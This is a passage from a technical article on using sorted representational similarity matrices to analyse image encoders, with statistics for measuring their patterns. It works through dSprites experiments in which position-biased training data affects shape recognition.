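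Cain recommends either measures that linear maps cannot change or a fixed convention such as whitening. For a sorted matrix, it seems better to compute the plain, centred and whitened versions and compare them. A pattern that appears only after centring was probably hidden by an offset. If shape blocks appear in the centred matrix but not the whitened one, they come from the large variance of the dimensions that carry shape, and an equivalent network with a different scale might not have them.

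## Sorting the matrix and measuring the pattern

Once every test image has an embedding, a few lines of code produce the sorted matrix and a first number for the strength of its pattern:

```
Z = embeddings, one row per image
Z = Z - mean of each column          # optional: centring
Z = Z / length of each row
S = Z × transpose of Z               # S[i, j] = cosine of images i and j
order = image numbers, sorted by the attribute
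plot S[order, order] with colour limits -1 and 1
same = pairs i < j that share the attribute's value
different = all other pairs i < j
contrast = mean of S over same - mean of S over different
```

After the third line, every embedding has length one, so the dot product of two rows is their cosine, and one matrix multiplication gives the cosines of all pairs. An all-zero embedding has no direction, and normalising it divides by zero. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by setting a tiny minimum for the product of the two embeddings' lengths.

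Matrix multiplication also saves memory. For the tutorial's 4,000 test images, the resulting matrix takes 64 megabytes at four bytes per number. Code that lines up every pair of embeddings before multiplying can need an intermediate array of 4,000 × 4,000 × 84 numbers, or about 5.4 gigabytes. One of the tutorial's functions works this way, so it fills in the matrix block by block to avoid running out of memory.

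### Blocks, bands and corners

Tonnaer's thesis treats shape in dSprites as categorical and the other attributes as continuous, with orientation also cyclic. Each kind of attribute produces a different pattern in a sorted matrix.

A categorical attribute produces blocks along the diagonal, one for each value. A block's area grows with the square of the number of images in it, so the block for a value shared by a tenth of the images fills only a hundredth of the matrix. The rectangles off the diagonal contain the similarities between images with different values. In the matrix of their shape-trained encoder, Ghosh and colleagues thought that hearts and squares looked slightly more similar than ellipses and squares did, but they call the difference subtle. Averaging the cosines within each block and rectangle reduces the 16 million cells to a three-by-three table, which makes such comparisons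 easy.

If embeddings change gradually with an ordered attribute, such as horizontal position, a matrix sorted by that attribute has a band of high similarity along the diagonal, and similarity falls towards the top right and bottom left corners. The tutorial's variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels, is an example. Its matrix shows the clearest structure when the images are sorted by horizontal or vertical position, because shapes at nearby positions have more similar embeddings than shapes far apart.

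For a circular attribute, high similarities appear along the diagonal and also in the top right and bottom left corners, where an ordered attribute would have the lowest similarities. For example, hearts at 5 degrees and 355 degrees are at opposite ends of the sorted list but differ by only 10 degrees.

These patterns are visible only if the rows are in a suitable order. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a tutorial by Bossio, Butkus and van den Bosch, uses brain recordings of eight people who looked at 90 photographs, the first 45 without faces and the last 45 with faces. The dissimilarity matrices of a face-selective brain region show a two-by-two block pattern, which the tutorial attributes to this order.

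### Ties and colour scales

Sorting 1,000 images by shape leaves more than 300 images tied within each shape, and the order of the tied images affects the plot. Matthey and colleagues generated dSprites by varying one attribute at a time, starting with vertical and then horizontal position. If a sample keeps the file's order and the sorting routine leaves ties in their original order, the images at each horizontal position stay grouped by shape. A matrix sorted by horizontal position can then contain a small copy of the shape blocks for each pair of positions, and readers could mistake the resulting grid for an effect of position. Shuffling the images before sorting turns the grid into speckle.

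If the images are sorted by shape and then by position within each shape, an encoder that responds to both attributes produces shape blocks with bands inside them. If the rectangles between different shapes also contain bands, a square and a heart at the same position have embeddings with something in common. If the bands appear only within the shape blocks, the encoder represents position differently for each shape.

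The colour scale can make a weak pattern look strong. Plotting software usually stretches the colours from the lowest to the highest value in the matrix. With that setting, the shape blocks in the earlier example would look about as vivid with an offset of 10 as they do for the original embeddings, although the contrast is 21 times smaller.

Matrices meant for comparison therefore need the same fixed scale. The plotting function of Ghosh and colleagues applies the same limits to every matrix in a figure and never makes them narrower than -1 to 1. When all the patterns are faint, a second figure with narrower limits can help if every matrix in it has the same limits. The diagonal is best left blank in that figure, since its ones would otherwise stretch an automatic scale.

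Downsampling and axis labels can also make the plot misleading. A panel 500 pixels wide has one pixel for every 64 cells of a 4,000-image matrix. If the software picks one of the 64 cells instead of averaging them, the plot looks noisier and faint blocks may disappear. The tutorial's code spaces the position labels evenly along the axis, so the labels are misplaced if the sample has more images at some positions than at others.

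### Orientation labels in dSprites

Orientation is the attribute most likely to give misleading results in dSprites, because some of the shapes have rotational symmetry. A square looks the same after a turn of 90 degrees and an ellipse after 180 degrees, while a heart needs a full turn. Images with different orientation labels can therefore look identical. *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) plots the rotations its network predicts against the true labels, and each shape's symmetry is visible in the plot.

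The images may not match pixel for pixel. In the dataset's description, shown in notebook.community's *dsprites reloading example*, the makers write that they made sure the pixel outputs differ. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) lists the labels as 40 values spaced evenly from 0 to 2π. If both ends are among the 40 values, the step is 360/39, or about 9.2 degrees, and no two labels are exactly 90 or 180 degrees apart. Squares ten steps apart would then look rotated by 2.3 degrees, and ellipses 19 or 20 steps apart by 4.6 degrees. At 64 by 64 pixels, such small rotations change little more than the edges. The labels 0 and 2π would mean the same orientation even for a heart, so only rounding could make those images differ.

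These near-duplicates change the pattern to look for. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) represents the orientation θ of a striped pattern, which also repeats every 180 degrees, as the point (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). Two such points have a cosine similarity of cos 2Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two angles. The same idea gives a separate prediction for each dSprites shape:

| Shape | Repeats after | Expected similarity | Bands in a matrix sorted over the full turn |
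|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 360° | cos Δ | The diagonal and two corners |
| Ellipse | 180° | cos 2Δ | The same, plus one band on each side of the diagonal |
| Square | 90° | cos 4Δ | The same as for hearts, plus three bands on each side |

Comparing squares with the heart's prediction, cos Δ, would give a score of about zero even if the encoder represented the visible orientation of every square perfectly, because cos 4Δ and cos Δ are uncorrelated over evenly spaced angles.

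Researchers have dealt with the symmetry in two ways. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) merges equivalent labels, so squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees share a label. This keeps every image but makes the orientation label depend on shape. Squares then have only labels below 90 degrees and ellipses only labels below 180 degrees, so the last sixth of a matrix sorted by orientation contains only hearts. An encoder that represents only shape would produce a block there.

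*Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) instead keeps only orientations from 0 to 90 degrees, which leaves 184,320 images, a quarter of the dataset. *DSReg* (2026) also restricts orientation to a quarter turn. This restriction keeps shape and orientation independent, but the orientation labels still mean different things for different shapes. Because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, a square at 85 degrees is only 5 degrees from looking like one at 0 degrees, while a heart at 85 degrees is 85 degrees away from one at 0.

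The researcher can avoid both problems by analysing orientation separately within each shape, using that shape's own prediction. This loses little, because it is unclear what it would mean for a heart and a square to have the same orientation.

### The contrast, and when it misleads

The simplest measure for a categorical attribute is the contrast, which the last line of the code computes. In the four-embedding example, the cosine of a pair was 0.8s + 0.2p, with s and p equal to 1 for a shared shape or position and -1 otherwise. Suppose the test set has many images of each of the four combinations, and every image of a combination has the same embedding as in the example. Half of the pairs with the same shape also share a position, so the position term averages out and their mean cosine is 0.8. The mean for pairs with different shapes is -0.8, so the contrast for shape is 0.8 - (-0.8) = 1.6.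 Likewise, the contrast for position is 0.2 - (-0.2) = 0.4.

Sharing a position makes embeddings more similar, but with only one image of each combination, and without the diagonal, the contrast for position is negative. Only two pairs share a position, the square and heart on the left and the square and heart on the right, and both have a cosine of -0.6. The four pairs at different positions have cosines of 0.6, 0.6, -1 and -1, with a mean of -0.2, so the contrast is -0.6 - (-0.2) = -0.4. It is negative because two different images at the same position must have different shapes, while half of the pairs at different positions have the same shape, and shape has a larger effect than position.

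With k images of each combination, the contrast for position is 0.4 - 0.8/(2k - 1) and the contrast for shape is 1.6 - 0.2/(2k - 1):

| Images per combination | Contrast for shape | Contrast for position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.400 | -0.400 |
| 2 | 1.533 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 1.589 | 0.358 |
| 100 | 1.599 | 0.396 |

Putting the diagonal back would restore the value of 0.4 in the first row, but it is generally a bad fix. If all four embeddings were perpendicular, including the diagonal would give both attributes a contrast of 0.5, even though the similarities between different images depend on neither attribute.

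A better remedy is to compare pairs that share a position with pairs that don't, while holding constant whether their shapes match. Among pairs with different shapes, those that share a position have a cosine of -0.6 and the rest have -1, so the difference is 0.4 even with one image per combination. The problem arises in test sets with exactly equal numbers of each combination. In a random sample from a large balanced collection, the shapes of two different images are independent of their positions, so the contrast is correct on average.

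### Similarity as a function of distance

For a continuous attribute, the contrast depends on how finely one divides the values. For example, two encoders might respond only to the 32 horizontal positions in dSprites. In one, the cosine falls steadily from 1 for images at the same position to -1 for images at opposite edges. In the other, the cosine is 1 at the same position, 0.5 one step away and 0 beyond that.

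| Encoder | Contrast with 32 positions | Contrast with left and right halves |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Local | 0.97 | 0.12 |

When images are grouped by 32 separate positions, the local encoder seems to depend more on position. Grouping them into two halves nearly eliminates its contrast, because most images in the same half are more than one step apart.

Plotting similarity against distance avoids the choice. The researcher groups all pairs by how far apart their attribute values are and computes the mean cosine of each group. The curve is a straight line from 1 to -1 for the encoder whose similarities fall steadily, while for the local encoder it drops to zero within two steps and stays there. A flat curve means that similarity doesn't change, on average, with distance in the attribute. For a circular attribute, the curve should rise again as the difference approaches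 a full turn. The curve for squares in dSprites would peak every 90 degrees if plotted against the difference in orientation label.

The far end of the curve is the least reliable. If 1,000 images are spread evenly over 32 positions, about 30,200 pairs are one step apart but only about 980 are 31 steps apart. Those 980 pairs come from about 60 images at the two edges, so a few unusual images can change the last point noticeably.

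### A statistic based on ranks

Ecologists often compare groups of samples with a rank-based relative of the contrast called ANOSIM (analysis of similarities), which K. R. Clarke introduced. To apply it to an RSM, a researcher ranks all M = n(n - 1)/2 pairs from the most similar to the least similar and computes

R = (r_B - r_W) / (M/2)

where r_B is the mean rank of pairs with different attribute values (between groups) and r_W is the mean rank of pairs with the same value (within groups). R is 1 if every pair within a group is more similar than every pair between groups, and it is about 0 if the grouping makes no difference.

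In the four-embedding example with many images per combination, R is 1 for shape and 0.5 for position. The offset that reduced the contrast for shape to 0.067 leaves both values unchanged, because it doesn't alter the order of the similarities. This makes R useful when encoders have very different ranges of cosines.

However, R ignores the size of the differences. If the weights of shape and position in the cosine were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the attributes would contribute almost equally, but R would still be 1 and 0.5, as it would with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The contrast is more informative about how much each attribute contributes, and R works better as a check that a result doesn't depend on the scale of the cosines.

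### Separating correlated attributes

Both the contrast and R treat one attribute at a time, so an attribute can get a high score merely because it is correlated with another. Regression can separate the two. For each attribute, the researcher builds a model matrix, a table of the similarities that would be expected if only that attribute mattered. For a categorical attribute, the entry is 1 if two images share a value and 0 if they don't. For an ordered attribute it can be minus the distance between the two values, and for a circular one the cosine of the difference in angle. The regression then finds the weighted sum of model matrices that fits the RSM best:

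S(i, j) = b₀ + b₁ × shape(i, j) + b₂ × position(i, j) + error

The fit uses only the cells above the diagonal. For the four images with one image per combination, it gives b₀ = -1, b₁ = 1.6 and b₂ = 0.4, which reproduce all six cosines exactly. The contrast for position in the same data was -0.4, but the regression gets the right sign because it estimates the effect of sharing a position while holding shape fixed.

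The regression also correctly separates shape from position for the earlier shape-only encoder. Position had a spurious contrast of 0.49 there because 80% of the images of each shape placed it in one third of the picture. The regression gives shape a coefficient of 1 and position a coefficient of 0, because the shape matrix alone fits every cell.

The more correlated shape and position are, the harder it is to separate their effects by regression. In that example, the correlation between the two model matrices is 0.49, and it rises to 0.94 if 98% of each shape's images are in its own third. The estimates then depend on the remaining 2% of images.

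The coefficients can also mislead if the model matrices describe the attributes poorly. Suppose the encoder responds to exact position, but the model matrix records only whether two images are in the same third. The matrix then misses some of the effect of position, and the regression may assign part of it to shape if shape is correlated with exact position within the thirds. Because the regression adds up separate effects, it also cannot describe an encoder that responds to position for hearts but not for squares, unless the researcher adds a matrix for that combination.

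The RSM of the raw pixels can serve as another model matrix. If the coefficient for position stays high when the pixel matrix is included, it reflects more than the overlap between shapes at nearby positions, at least to the extent that a linear fit can separate the two. Coefficients for different kinds of model matrix have different units, so a larger coefficient doesn't by itself mean a stronger effect. One may give the change in cosine for sharing a shape, and another the change per step of distance.

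### Significance with pairs that are not independent

An RSM of 1,000 images has 499,500 different pairs. Their similarities aren't independent, because each image is in 999 of the pairs, and one image with an unusual embedding changes a whole row and column. A standard t-test would wrongly treat every pair as an independent measurement.

The error can be large. If each similarity were the sum of two random numbers, one for each image in the pair, the true standard error of the matrix's mean would be about 32 times what the formula for independent pairs gives.

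A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels of whole images. The researcher keeps the matrix as it is, reassigns the attribute values to the images at random and recomputes the contrast, ANOSIM's R or a regression coefficient. To get the p-value after 999 shuffles, the researcher counts the shuffled results at least as high as the real one, adds one and divides by 1,000. Shuffling the matrix's cells separately would break up its rows and columns and bring back the false assumption that the cells are independent.

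The four-image example is small enough to list every possibility, since there are only three ways to divide four images into two pairs. Dividing them by shape gives a contrast of 1.4, dividing them by position gives -0.4, and the remaining division, which pairs each square with the heart on the other side, gives -1. Shape's contrast is the highest of the three, but its p-value is 1/3, because a random labelling has a one in three chance of giving the same division. The three contrasts add up to zero, which also explains why position's is negative when shape's is so high.

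An ordinary shuffle tests whether the similarities are related to an attribute at all, even if only through a correlated attribute. For the shape-only encoder with the imbalanced test set, the position contrast of 0.49 would be highly significant. To test whether position matters beyond shape, the researcher can shuffle position labels only among images with the same shape. The number of images of each shape in each third then stays the same, so every shuffle gives exactly 0.49 and the p-value is 1.

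Testing several attributes raises the chance of a false positive. For the five attributes of dSprites, a simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05.

### New images and new training runs

A researcher can use the bootstrap to estimate the contrast's margin of error, which a p-value does not provide. The bootstrap draws 1,000 images with replacement from the original 1,000, recomputes the contrast, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results indicates how much the contrast would vary with a new set of test images. Bossio and colleagues resample their photographs this way, and the blocks for faces generally remain because the images stay in order.

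Drawing with replacement puts some images into the sample more than once. The cosine between two copies of an image is always 1, so these pairs have to be left out. With 1,000 images and 32 positions, they make up only 0.1% of all pairs but about 3% of the pairs that share a position. An encoder with no position structure and an average cosine of zero would get a contrast of about 0.03 from the copies alone.

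A conclusion about a training method needs several encoders trained with different random seeds, because training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. Resampling images doesn't show how the results would change if the encoder were trained again. Even the same code can give different results. Ghosh and colleagues report the test accuracy of their supervised training code as 98.70% in one place and 98.03% in another. Similarity matrices may vary more than accuracy does, since networks with very different cosines can give the same outputs.

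The number of training runs, more than the number of images, limits how strong the evidence can be that biased training data produced a pattern. With three encoders trained on biased data and three on unbiased data, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value in a permutation test is 0.05. With five of each, there are 252 ways, and the smallest p-value is about 0.004.

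To generalise to new images and new training runs together, we can resample both at once, but this overcounts some of the variance without a correction. Bossio and colleagues, who resample people instead of encoders, warn that the uncorrected method counts the variance from measurement noise three times, and they use software that corrects for it. An encoder that gives the same embedding every time has no measurement noise, but the uncorrected method also overcounts variation specific to one combination of encoder and image.

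### Significant but small

With enough images, even a negligible contrast is statistically significant. For the shape-only encoder and 1,000 randomly chosen images, a position contrast of 0.01 would be about seven standard deviations from zero, but too small to see on a colour scale from -1 to 1. The shape contrast in the four-image example was 140 times as large, but its p-value was 1/3.

The p-value therefore belongs next to the contrast and its margin of error, along with the contrasts for raw pixels and an untrained encoder on the same images. Using the same resampled images for all three matrices in each round gives a margin of error for the differences between their contrasts.

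## A complete example with shape and position

Two studies of dSprites show how sorted matrices behave when researchers know every attribute of every image. The tutorial by Ghosh and colleagues compares encoders with the same architecture but different training. O'Mahony and colleagues keep the training method fixed and gradually strengthen the link between shape and position in the training images. Both studies use very small networks. The tutorial's encoder has about 344,000 weights, while ResNet-18 has more than 11 million, so the results are better evidence of how the method works than of how larger encoders behave.

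### One architecture, different training

The supervised encoder and its readout were trained together for ten passes through 16,000 images labelled by shape. Two encoders were trained without labels: the variational autoencoder for 300 passes to compress and reconstruct images, and the SimCLR encoder for 60 passes to give altered copies of an image similar embeddings. Another encoder kept its random initial weights.

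For every encoder except the supervised one, Ghosh and colleagues froze the weights and trained a linear classifier to predict shape from the embeddings. Its accuracy therefore measures how well a linear classifier can decode shape. They also trained one directly on the pixels, without plotting a matrix for them. The results on the 4,000 test images were:

| Encoder | Matrix sorted by shape | Matrix sorted by other attributes | Shape accuracy |
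|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | Not plotted | Not plotted | 39.55% |
| Untrained | Only the diagonal | Only the diagonal | 44.67% |
| Variational autoencoder | Hardly any structure | Clearest for horizontal and vertical position, weak for scale | 45.75% |
| SimCLR | Almost as strong as for the supervised encoder | Quite strong for scale, almost none for orientation or position | 97.53% |
| Supervised | Clear blocks | Much less structure than for shape | 98.70% |

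Guessing would give 33.33% accuracy. The two encoders with strong shape blocks have by far the highest accuracies. Ghosh and colleagues predicted from the autoencoder's matrix that a shape classifier would do poorly on its embeddings, and it did. This kind of prediction can fail, though. In the four-image example, position was perfectly decodable but produced no blocks.

The matrices also show differences between encoders with similar accuracies. The accuracies of the untrained encoder and the autoencoder differ by only 1.08 percentage points, which is too little to rank them because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. But the autoencoder's matrix has position structure that the untrained encoder's lacks. Likewise, the SimCLR and supervised encoders classify shape almost equally well, but only the SimCLR encoder also separates images strongly by scale.

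Strong shape blocks should also make a classifier easier to learn from few examples, since images of the same shape already have similar embeddings. The tutorial's results fit this. With labels for only 5% of the training images (800 images), the classifier on the SimCLR embeddings stayed above 90% accuracy, while a supervised network trained from scratch on the same fraction reached about 45%. The classifiers on the untrained and autoencoder embeddings stayed below 50% however many labels they had.

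### Why the untrained similarities are near zero

The untrained encoder gives most pairs of different images a similarity close to zero. Random weights alone would not produce this, because its last rectifier would normally keep the average similarity well above zero.

The batch normalisation after that rectifier lowers the average similarity, but only because the plotting function leaves an untrained encoder in training mode. The encoder then subtracts the mean embedding of each batch of 1,000 test images. In evaluation mode, it would use its initial stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, which would leave the embeddings almost unchanged. No similarity could then be negative, and the matrix would probably look bright all over.

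Centring explains the average, but individual similarities could still be far from it. They stay close to zero only if the embeddings vary in many directions. For example, if the 84 numbers were independent, the cosines would have a standard deviation of about 1/√84, or 0.11.

The supervised encoder ends in the same normalisation step, so its similarities should also average roughly zero. If its embeddings formed three perfectly tight, evenly spaced clusters of equal size, one per shape, pairs with the same shape would have a cosine of 1 and all other pairs -0.5. The shape blocks in the matrix therefore distinguish the trained encoder from the untrained one, but the average similarity doesn't.

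The untrained encoder's matrix also has no visible position bands, even though shapes at nearby positions share pixels. The architecture alone is therefore unlikely to explain the position structure in the autoencoder's matrix. The untrained encoder's accuracy is still 11 points above chance, so its embeddings contain some shape information that the plot doesn't show.

### Position in the autoencoder

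The decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, reconstructs each image from its 84-number embedding. Ghosh and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye. They preserved position very well, and scale and orientation well. Ellipses kept their shape, squares lost some sharpness, and hearts were reconstructed worst because they lost their sharp angles.

The embeddings must therefore contain more information about shape than the matrix suggests. They probably also contain more than the 45.75% accuracy suggests, because the decoder has several layers and can use combinations of numbers that a linear classifier can't. The classifier's accuracy was almost the same on the training images, at 46.48%, so overfitting wasn't the problem. Training a more flexible classifier on the reconstructions would help show how much shape information survives, because any it found there must have passed through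 the embedding.

The training objective probably explains why position is more prominent. It penalises errors pixel by pixel, and a wrong position usually affects more pixels than a wrong outline. Moving a 20-pixel-wide square sideways by 10 pixels changes 400 pixels, since 200 turn black and 200 turn white. Replacing the square with a circle of the same area and centre changes only about 70. An encoder that records positions accurately and outlines roughly can therefore achieve a fairly low error.

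### What SimCLR learned to ignore

The SimCLR encoder's matrix largely reflects the alterations used in training. Ghosh and colleagues rotated each image by up to 90 degrees in either direction, shifted it by up to 20% of its width and height, and rescaled it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Training therefore discouraged the encoder from representing anything these alterations changed.

This worked for position and orientation. The centres of dSprites shapes lie within a central area about 32 pixels wide, and the shifts alone can put two copies almost 26 pixels apart horizontally. The rotation turns the whole image around its centre, so it can also move a shape from the left edge to the top or bottom. The original position therefore helps little in matching the copies.

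Scale remained quite prominent in the matrix even though the alterations included resizing, possibly because the resizing was too mild. Two copies of an image can differ in size by at most a factor of 1.5, but the largest dSprites shapes are twice as wide as the smallest. Even after resizing, the smallest shapes never become as large as the largest ones, so size still helps to tell different images apart. Plotting the matrix again with a wider range of resizing would test this explanation.

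### When clusters merge

SimCLR also needs to push apart the embeddings of different images. Otherwise, the encoder could satisfy the objective by giving every image the same embedding. During training of the encoder described above, each image was compared with all the others in its batch of 1,000. In another version, Ghosh and colleagues used only two random comparisons per image.

The resulting matrix no longer separated squares from ellipses. In a histogram of its similarities, the density near 1 rose from about 1 to 3.5, and more values were near -1. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the negative values to the few comparisons that remained in the objective.

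The final normalisation step could also explain this. Suppose squares and ellipses merge into one tight cluster, hearts form another, and the average embedding is zero. The two clusters must then lie in exactly opposite directions, because otherwise the embeddings wouldn't average to zero. Pairs within a cluster would have a cosine of 1 and pairs from different clusters a cosine of -1. Real clusters are looser, but merging two shapes would still push similarities towards both extremes.

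Ghosh and colleagues expected from the matrix that a classifier would recognise hearts reasonably well but confuse squares with ellipses. Its accuracy was 66.75%, almost the same as the 66.7% expected from a classifier that identifies every heart and guesses between the other two shapes. Other combinations of errors could give the same total, so confirming this explanation would require separate accuracies for each shape.

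### Training data in which position predicts shape

For the tutorial's last experiment, Ghosh and colleagues changed the training data, keeping only squares from the left 30% of the horizontal range, ellipses from the middle 30% and hearts from the right 30%. This left 5,808 training images, in which position predicted shape perfectly. Position did not predict shape in the 5,808 images used to train the control networks or in the 1,000 test images.

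Ghosh and colleagues describe the results in words. The supervised network's accuracy fell to chance, as did that of the classifiers on the untrained and autoencoder embeddings. The classifier on the SimCLR embeddings stayed accurate and outperformed its control.

A network that classified shapes purely by position would score at about chance on this test, because only a third of the images at each position show the shape that position predicts. But a network that had learned nothing would also score at chance. Comparing accuracy on squares at the left with accuracy on squares at the right could distinguish the two. If the network relied on position, the first would be nearly perfect and the second close to zero. Ghosh and colleagues say the network may rely on position but don't report these two accuracies.

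The matrix for the version of SimCLR trained on the full data showed almost no position structure, which fits SimCLR's success. A classifier can't make much use of position if the embeddings barely depend on it, even when position predicts every training label. However, the untrained encoder's matrix showed no position bands either, and its classifier still fell to chance. That classifier may have used position information that wasn't visible in the plot.

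The tutorial has no matrices for the encoders trained on biased data, so it doesn't show whether position bands would have given a warning.

### Increasing the bias step by step

O'Mahony and colleagues plotted such matrices for supervised networks. Their network has as many convolutional and fully connected layers as the tutorial's, and they paired the same shapes with the same positions. They varied the bias level b, which is the share of training images replaced by images whose position matches their shape. A third of the remaining images match by chance, so position matches shape in

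b + (1 - b)/3

of the training images. At b = 0.4, for instance, this gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 60%.

They trained five networks at each level and tested them on a fair set, in which position was unrelated to shape. The paper plots mean accuracies with 95% confidence intervals and describes the patterns in the matrices of 1,000 test images as follows:

| Bias level | Position matches shape in training | Matrix sorted by shape | Matrix sorted by horizontal position | Accuracy on the fair test set |
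|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Higher similarity within each shape | No pattern | High |
| 0.4 | 60% | Clear for squares and ellipses, blurred for hearts | Mostly random, with small bands | Higher than at 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | Clearer than at 0 | Some pattern | Highest |
| 0.7 | 80% | Less clean | More structure | Reduced |
| 0.9 | 93% | No clear pattern | Clear pattern | Near chance |

The test set is fair, so the position patterns can't come from a correlation with shape in the test images. The bands at higher levels probably don't come from overlapping pixels alone either, since the matrix without bias has no bands even though it uses the same architecture and the same kind of test image.

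At b = 0.9, the accuracies suggest even without the matrix that the networks relied on position. A rule based only on position would be right for 93% of the training images at this level but only a third of the fair test images. The networks showed a similar pattern. Their training accuracy was high, as it was at every bias level, but their test accuracy was near chance. To do better than 93% in training, a network would also have to fit the exceptions, which it could do by memorising them rather than learning to recognise shapes.

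### The gain from mild bias

Networks trained at bias levels from 0.1 to 0.5 did better on the fair test set than networks trained without bias. Position carries no information about shape in that test set, so the gain can't come from using position at test time. It must come from something that changed during training, most plausibly better recognition of shape.

The matrices partly support this. At b = 0.5, where accuracy was highest, the shape pattern was clearer than without bias. However, hearts were blurred at b = 0.4, where accuracy had also improved, so the clarity of the patterns does not fully match the accuracies.

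O'Mahony and colleagues conjecture that position gives the network an extra signal early on, which helps training find a better solution. The result was similar in the tutorial, where the biased version of SimCLR learned faster and outperformed its control. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the biased images varied less, which made the task easier. Both explanations concern how easy the networks are to train, so one test would be to train the unbiased networks for longer. If they caught up, the bias would have made learning faster without improving the final result.

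### Does position affect the output at mild bias?

The matrices at b = 0.4 and 0.5 show position structure that can't be detected from the test accuracies. This is probably the best argument for the method in either study, because someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the bias was harmless or even helpful.

It is less clear whether the networks' answers depended on position at these levels. Suppose a network answers by position on a share f of the fair test images and by shape on the rest, and never mistakes a shape. Its accuracy is then 1 - 2f/3, because position gives the right answer a third of the time by chance. An accuracy of 97%, for example, would mean f was 4.5%. If some errors had other causes, f would be smaller. A network with high accuracy therefore can't have based many of its answers on position alone.

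Position could still influence the scores behind the answers. At a given position in the training data, the matching shape is (1 + 2b)/(1 - b) times as common as either of the other shapes, where b is the bias level. This ratio is 3 at b = 0.4, 8 at b = 0.7 and 28 at b = 0.9. A classifier that combined the evidence optimally for its training data would use this ratio for every image. At a ratio of 3, position would change the answer only when the shape was hard to recognise, but at 28 it could outweigh fairly strong evidence from the shape.

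O'Mahony and colleagues found hints of this at b = 0.4 when they ranked images by the network's score for "square". The six highest-scoring images were all large squares, and they weren't obviously concentrated on the left. They also drew six images at random from around the point where the score changes sign, where the network was unsure. The three that weren't squares were all on the left, where most of the training squares had been, while only one of the three squares was on the left.

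If position had no effect on the score, the chance that three given images would all be on the left would be about 1 in 27. But the sample is tiny, and the researchers were looking for this pattern. Comparing the average score of all non-squares on the left with that of non-squares elsewhere would give much stronger evidence and require no new training.

### How much weight the matrices can bear

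O'Mahony and colleagues published the work in a peer-reviewed conference paper, but the dSprites experiment is a pilot for the paper's main subject, a retraining method. They judged the patterns in the matrices by eye and reported no measure of their strength. The difference between b = 0 and b = 0.9 is probably real, since the position pattern goes from absent to clear while the shape pattern fades. The small bands at b = 0.4 are more doubtful. Marks in the figure make them easier to see but also direct readers' attention to them.

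The unbiased encoder (b = 0) may also depend slightly on position, even though its plot shows no pattern. With 1,000 images, a position contrast of 0.01 can be statistically significant but invisible in a plot. For the same reason, the bias may start to have an effect at levels too low to produce visible bands. Computing the contrast at each level, or fitting a regression on shape and position together, would put all the levels on the same scale.

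It's also unclear how much the matrices would vary between training runs, because the paper shows only one pair of sorted matrices per bias level, while the accuracies summarise five runs. The hearts are blurred at b = 0.4 but clearer at 0 and 0.5, which could be due to the bias or to that particular network. Computing the contrasts for all five networks at each of the five levels in the table would help distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether networks with more position structure do worse on the fair test than others at the same bias level.

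Sorting the same matrices by vertical position would be another control. Vertical position affects pixel overlap much as horizontal position does, but the training data didn't link it to shape. Bands that appeared only for horizontal position would therefore suggest that the bias in the training data caused them. The form of the pattern could also help separate the two explanations, since a network that learned to distinguish left, middle and right should produce three blocks, while one that only preserved pixel overlap should produce a smooth band along the diagonal.

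Even with such measurements, the matrices would show only how strongly position and shape organise the embeddings. The evidence that networks failed to recognise shape comes from the fair test accuracies. The loss of shape blocks at b = 0.9 does not establish that the embeddings no longer contain shape information, and the paper's retraining results on photographs give reason to doubt that they have lost it.

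The tutorial's results partly support the accuracies. When its supervised network was trained on data in which position always matched shape, accuracy fell to chance, much as it did for the networks of O'Mahony and colleagues at b = 0.9. Because the two studies use very similar networks and images, their agreement is little evidence about other architectures. The tutorial can't be used to check the matrices because it plots them only for encoders trained without the bias.

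## Using the method on pretrained encoders and natural images

In dSprites, every shape occurs at every position and the labels cover everything that varies. Collections of photographs have neither property. The labels in ImageNet, a standard training set for classifiers, identify the object in each photograph but not the camera, the lighting or the viewing angle. Attributes also occur together, for example when most photographs of birds have sky behind them, and some combinations can't exist. A slide of tumour tissue comes from one patient with one kind of cancer, so nobody can collect the same slide with a different cancer. Sorting photographs by one attribute therefore partly sorts them by others, including some that nobody has labelled.

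The makers of pretrained encoders often keep the training images private, so a researcher may not know whether the encoder was trained on the test images, or which attributes were correlated in the training images.

### Substitutes for a full set of combinations

One substitute is to collect matched pairs, which differ in one attribute and agree in as many others as possible. For *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a smartphone and with an older digital camera, from the same angle and without flash. They used one photograph of each pair as a search query and checked whether its partner was the most similar image in the collection. All the encoders they tested found the partner less often when the other images came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder with otherwise near-perfect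 results could drop below 85%.

Differences in subject can't explain this, since both cameras photographed the same things. But the smartphones all dated from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier, so the pairs don't show whether the encoders respond to the lens, the sensor or the phone's image processing.

Ramos and colleagues made controlled edits to existing photographs, varying their compression, sharpening and size, and classified each test photograph by its nearest neighbours among the training photographs. Random compression levels lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy changed much more when compression was correlated with class, for instance when only photographs of the wrong classes had the test image's compression level. CLIP and other encoders trained to match images with text were the most sensitive. The similarities directly determine the output in this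 test, so there is no separately trained readout that could filter out the compression.

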